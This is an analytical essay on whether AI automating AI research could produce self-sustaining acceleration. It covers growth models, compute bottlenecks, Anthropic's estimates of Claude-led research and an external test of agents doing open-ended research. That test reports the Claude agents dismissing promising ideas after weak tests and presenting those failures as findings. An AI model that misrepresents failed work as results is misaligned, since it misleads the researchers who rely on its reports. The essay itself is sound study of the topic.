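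| Share of research tasks AI can do | $2 billion of AI labour at $300 an hour | $2 billion of AI labour at $30 an hour | Free and unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 6.6 | 10.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 16.0 | 370 |
| Nearly all | 2.5 | 16.3 | No fixed limit |

A free AI that could do only 30% of research tasks would help this developer about as much as an AGI that costs $300 an hour. If the AGI's cost fell to $30 an hour, capacity could rise to 16 times its original level, though checking that much work would take about twice as many people as the developer employs.

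### Two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

A single 1.6-fold speed-up could soon fade, because ideas get harder to find. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips. Tadepalli writes the growth rate of AI technology as

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research capacity, and δ is a constant. λ is the elasticity that the example sets at one half, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When A rises by 1%, AI labour per unit of compute rises by η%, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. Progress keeps accelerating if both of these conditions hold:

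efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Even with a growing supply of AI labour, a laboratory is held back if some research tasks still need people. If AI can do almost every task, its labour supply may still grow too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of research. A costly AGI is initially at risk of this second problem.

Nobody can measure λ, η, μ and β separately, but the two ratios can be calculated from growth rates over a period of steady progress. Efficiency returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and laboratory staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep progress going.

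To estimate capability returns, he starts from the growth of METR's time horizons. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and excludes the part due to more training compute. He then estimates how research hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. In his baseline, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

| | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
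|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Median of simulations | 1.07 | 2.01 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Simulations in which the condition holds | 56% | 85% |

Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, since he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fastest fifth.

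The baseline for efficiency combines four estimates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to Gundlach and colleagues' figure for better algorithms on a science test, which alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36. Another estimate, which counts only improvements in training methods that work equally well at every scale, would give 0.10. The capability figure is also based on little data, because Tadepalli estimates the spread of long tasks from the only 15 of METR's human-timed tasks that take longer than four hours. If he included all tasks over one hour, capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 1.4, which is still enough.

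The model also doesn't capture AI that chooses research directions better than any person can, except as greater efficiency at that task. Some forecasters expect this ability to matter a great deal.

### After the first jump

These conditions describe the long run, when AI does nearly all the research. At first, people still supply about 40% of the example developer's research capacity, and they don't multiply when AI gets more efficient. Once AI is past the capability threshold, Tadepalli's equations imply that progress is accelerating at a given moment only if

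efficiency returns × X / (L + X) > 1

The example system would need efficiency returns of at least 1.65. At the baseline of 1.07, progress would jump when the system arrived, then slow slightly until AI supplied about 14 times as much research labour as people. To reach that ratio on the same $2 billion a year, the system would have to cost about $32 an hour.

Even without lasting acceleration, the system could shorten its own expensive period. Suppose efficiency would initially grow at Tadepalli's baseline rate without AI help, and that chips and human staff stay fixed. If n is the system's efficiency relative to its starting level, its yearly growth rate in logarithmic terms is

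0.92 × √(1 + 1.53n) × n^(−0.47)

The square root is the combined contribution of people and AI, and the last factor is the growing difficulty of research. Without AI researchers, the square root would be 1.

| Target | Time with 2,000 people alone | Time with $2 billion a year of AI labour as well |
|---|---|---|
| $79 an hour, to compete on 1-hour tasks | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| $32 an hour | 4.3 years | 1.7 years |

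Cheaper chips and new staff would shorten all four times. With AI labour, progress stays at roughly the same pace, because the growing number of AI researchers nearly makes up for research getting harder. So the developer would gain a good deal from the system even if it never set off a self-sustaining acceleration.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that acceleration sustains itself if each one-point AI improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. The index combines many benchmarks into one score.

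The threshold comes from two other estimates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so tripling research effort roughly triples algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must in turn triple research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. In the meantime, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded. A rate of 15% a point would have required a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the staff's own impressions. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean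 2% to 4% a point.

The threshold is as uncertain as the productivity figures. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that earlier analyses underestimated software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite its estimate of tenfold a year, which counts improvements at every stage of development. At that rate, if research inputs still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%. The fourfold gain would then exceed it, but METR's figures would still fall short.

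Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably isn't strong enough yet but is getting stronger. This is consistent with Tadepalli's result. His conditions apply when AI does almost all of the research, but their calculation covers a period when people did most of it, so better AI could affect only part of the work.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could get better at AI research without improving much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI research can keep accelerating even if only the narrow ones improve. An AI might learn quickly from tasks with automatic scoring, such as making code run faster, but improve more slowly at other work, where progress depends on data that only people can supply. A first AGI has broad capabilities by definition, but its price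 would probably fall first for work that is easy to check.

A burst of progress can end when AI has improved everything it can. Suppose half of the example system's $300 hourly cost comes from a process that AI researchers can make much cheaper, and half from one they can't. The cost then can't fall below $150, however much they improve the first process. Cunningham and colleagues call bursts that end this way "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and one of their examples is running models more efficiently. Reducing its own running cost may therefore be one of the research tasks best suited to a costly AGI.

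### The experiment bottleneck

Tadepalli's model omits the compute needed for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of this compute one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If every new idea needs a large experiment, thousands of extra AI researchers will mostly wait for chips.

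How much this matters depends on how well research labour can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to a 1% fall in the relative price of compute by using over 1% more of it per employee, compute and labour are substitutes. If the increase is less than 1%, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back research.

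Whitfill and Wu first estimated this elasticity at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models, and those have required more compute as the models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

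The table shows how much this matters for the example developer. It assumes that labour and experiments started out equally important, and that the $2 billion for AI researchers comes out of the budget for experiments and training, leaving $8 billion. In the last column, AI labour is free, so the full $10 billion goes to experiments and training.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with the example system | Research effort with free, unlimited AI labour |
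|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 1.4 times | 30 times |
| 2.58 | 1.6 times | No limit |

The developer loses by paying for AI researchers if the elasticity is near zero. It gains at the other values, and the gains are fairly similar. The elasticity matters far more later, when AI labour is cheap and plentiful.

Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is reliable. They had only 27 yearly observations and no direct data on research compute. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, so in the second estimate the number of experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first is fragile too, since it dropped to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently.

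An elasticity of exactly 1 lies between these two estimates. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suppose that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If compute is fixed, AI labour can increase only the remaining third, so the returns to research are a third of what they would otherwise be. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency returns by three would lower even the top of his 95% interval from 2.52 to below one. Even before this division, counting experiment compute as a research input lowers his baseline from 1.07 to about 0.80. Under these assumptions, self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware looks unlikely.

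One reply is that good researchers can manage with fewer experiments, by designing them carefully or testing ideas on small models first. Another, from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can test more ideas each year.

The second reply is weaker if experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make a company's research and training compute more productive in the same proportion. The company can run larger experiments, but it can't run more experiments at a given fraction of its best model's size.

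Small tests can also miss the most important ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review by the University of Chicago's XLab that found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. But developers may have found these methods because they were building ever larger models, and with fixed hardware they might look for different ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could answer part of the question by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, and that AI labour would make this cheaper.

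### Research led by Claude

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research AI does. Tadepalli reports that the company's Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far Claude had automated it. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision.

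Despite this rise, Anthropic reports no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. In Tadepalli's model, an AI that can do 26% of research tasks raises capacity at most 2.2-fold, even if its labour is free and unlimited. With an elasticity of one half, progress would be at most 1.5 times as fast. A doubling would take four times the original capacity, which even the example system doesn't provide for $2 billion. A developer could therefore be using a costly AGI in its research and still truthfully report that its pace hadn't doubled.

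Anthropic's figures suggest lower capability returns than Tadepalli estimates. The share of work that Claude didn't lead fell quickly, from about 99% to 74% in six months, but at less than a quarter of the rate his baseline implies. Using the observed rate in his formula gives capability returns of about 0.8 instead of 3.45, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. The true figure could be higher, because Claude may be able to lead more work than Anthropic gives it. One six-month period is also a weak basis for a trend.

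Other evidence from developers is harder to convert into an estimate of the speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI gave no starting share, and greater use of AI doesn't show how much faster the research went.

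### An outside test of AI-run research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could carry out a whole research project. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

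They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing faulty chip servers and running hundreds of experiments, and had thought of hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they dismissed promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

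AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking their approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol on different software failed in much the same way.

The test is small, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Newer models might also do better. But both agents left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent, so they didn't fail for lack of money. A costly AGI that gets its ability from using far more inference compute than today's systems will have to use that compute to reconsider a failing approach, which these agents didn't do.

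Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is this open-ended. In Tadepalli's model, that share limits how much today's kind of AI could add. If only people can do the tasks that make up 30% of research, free and unlimited AI labour could raise capacity at most 22-fold. If such tasks make up 70%, the limit is 2.5-fold.
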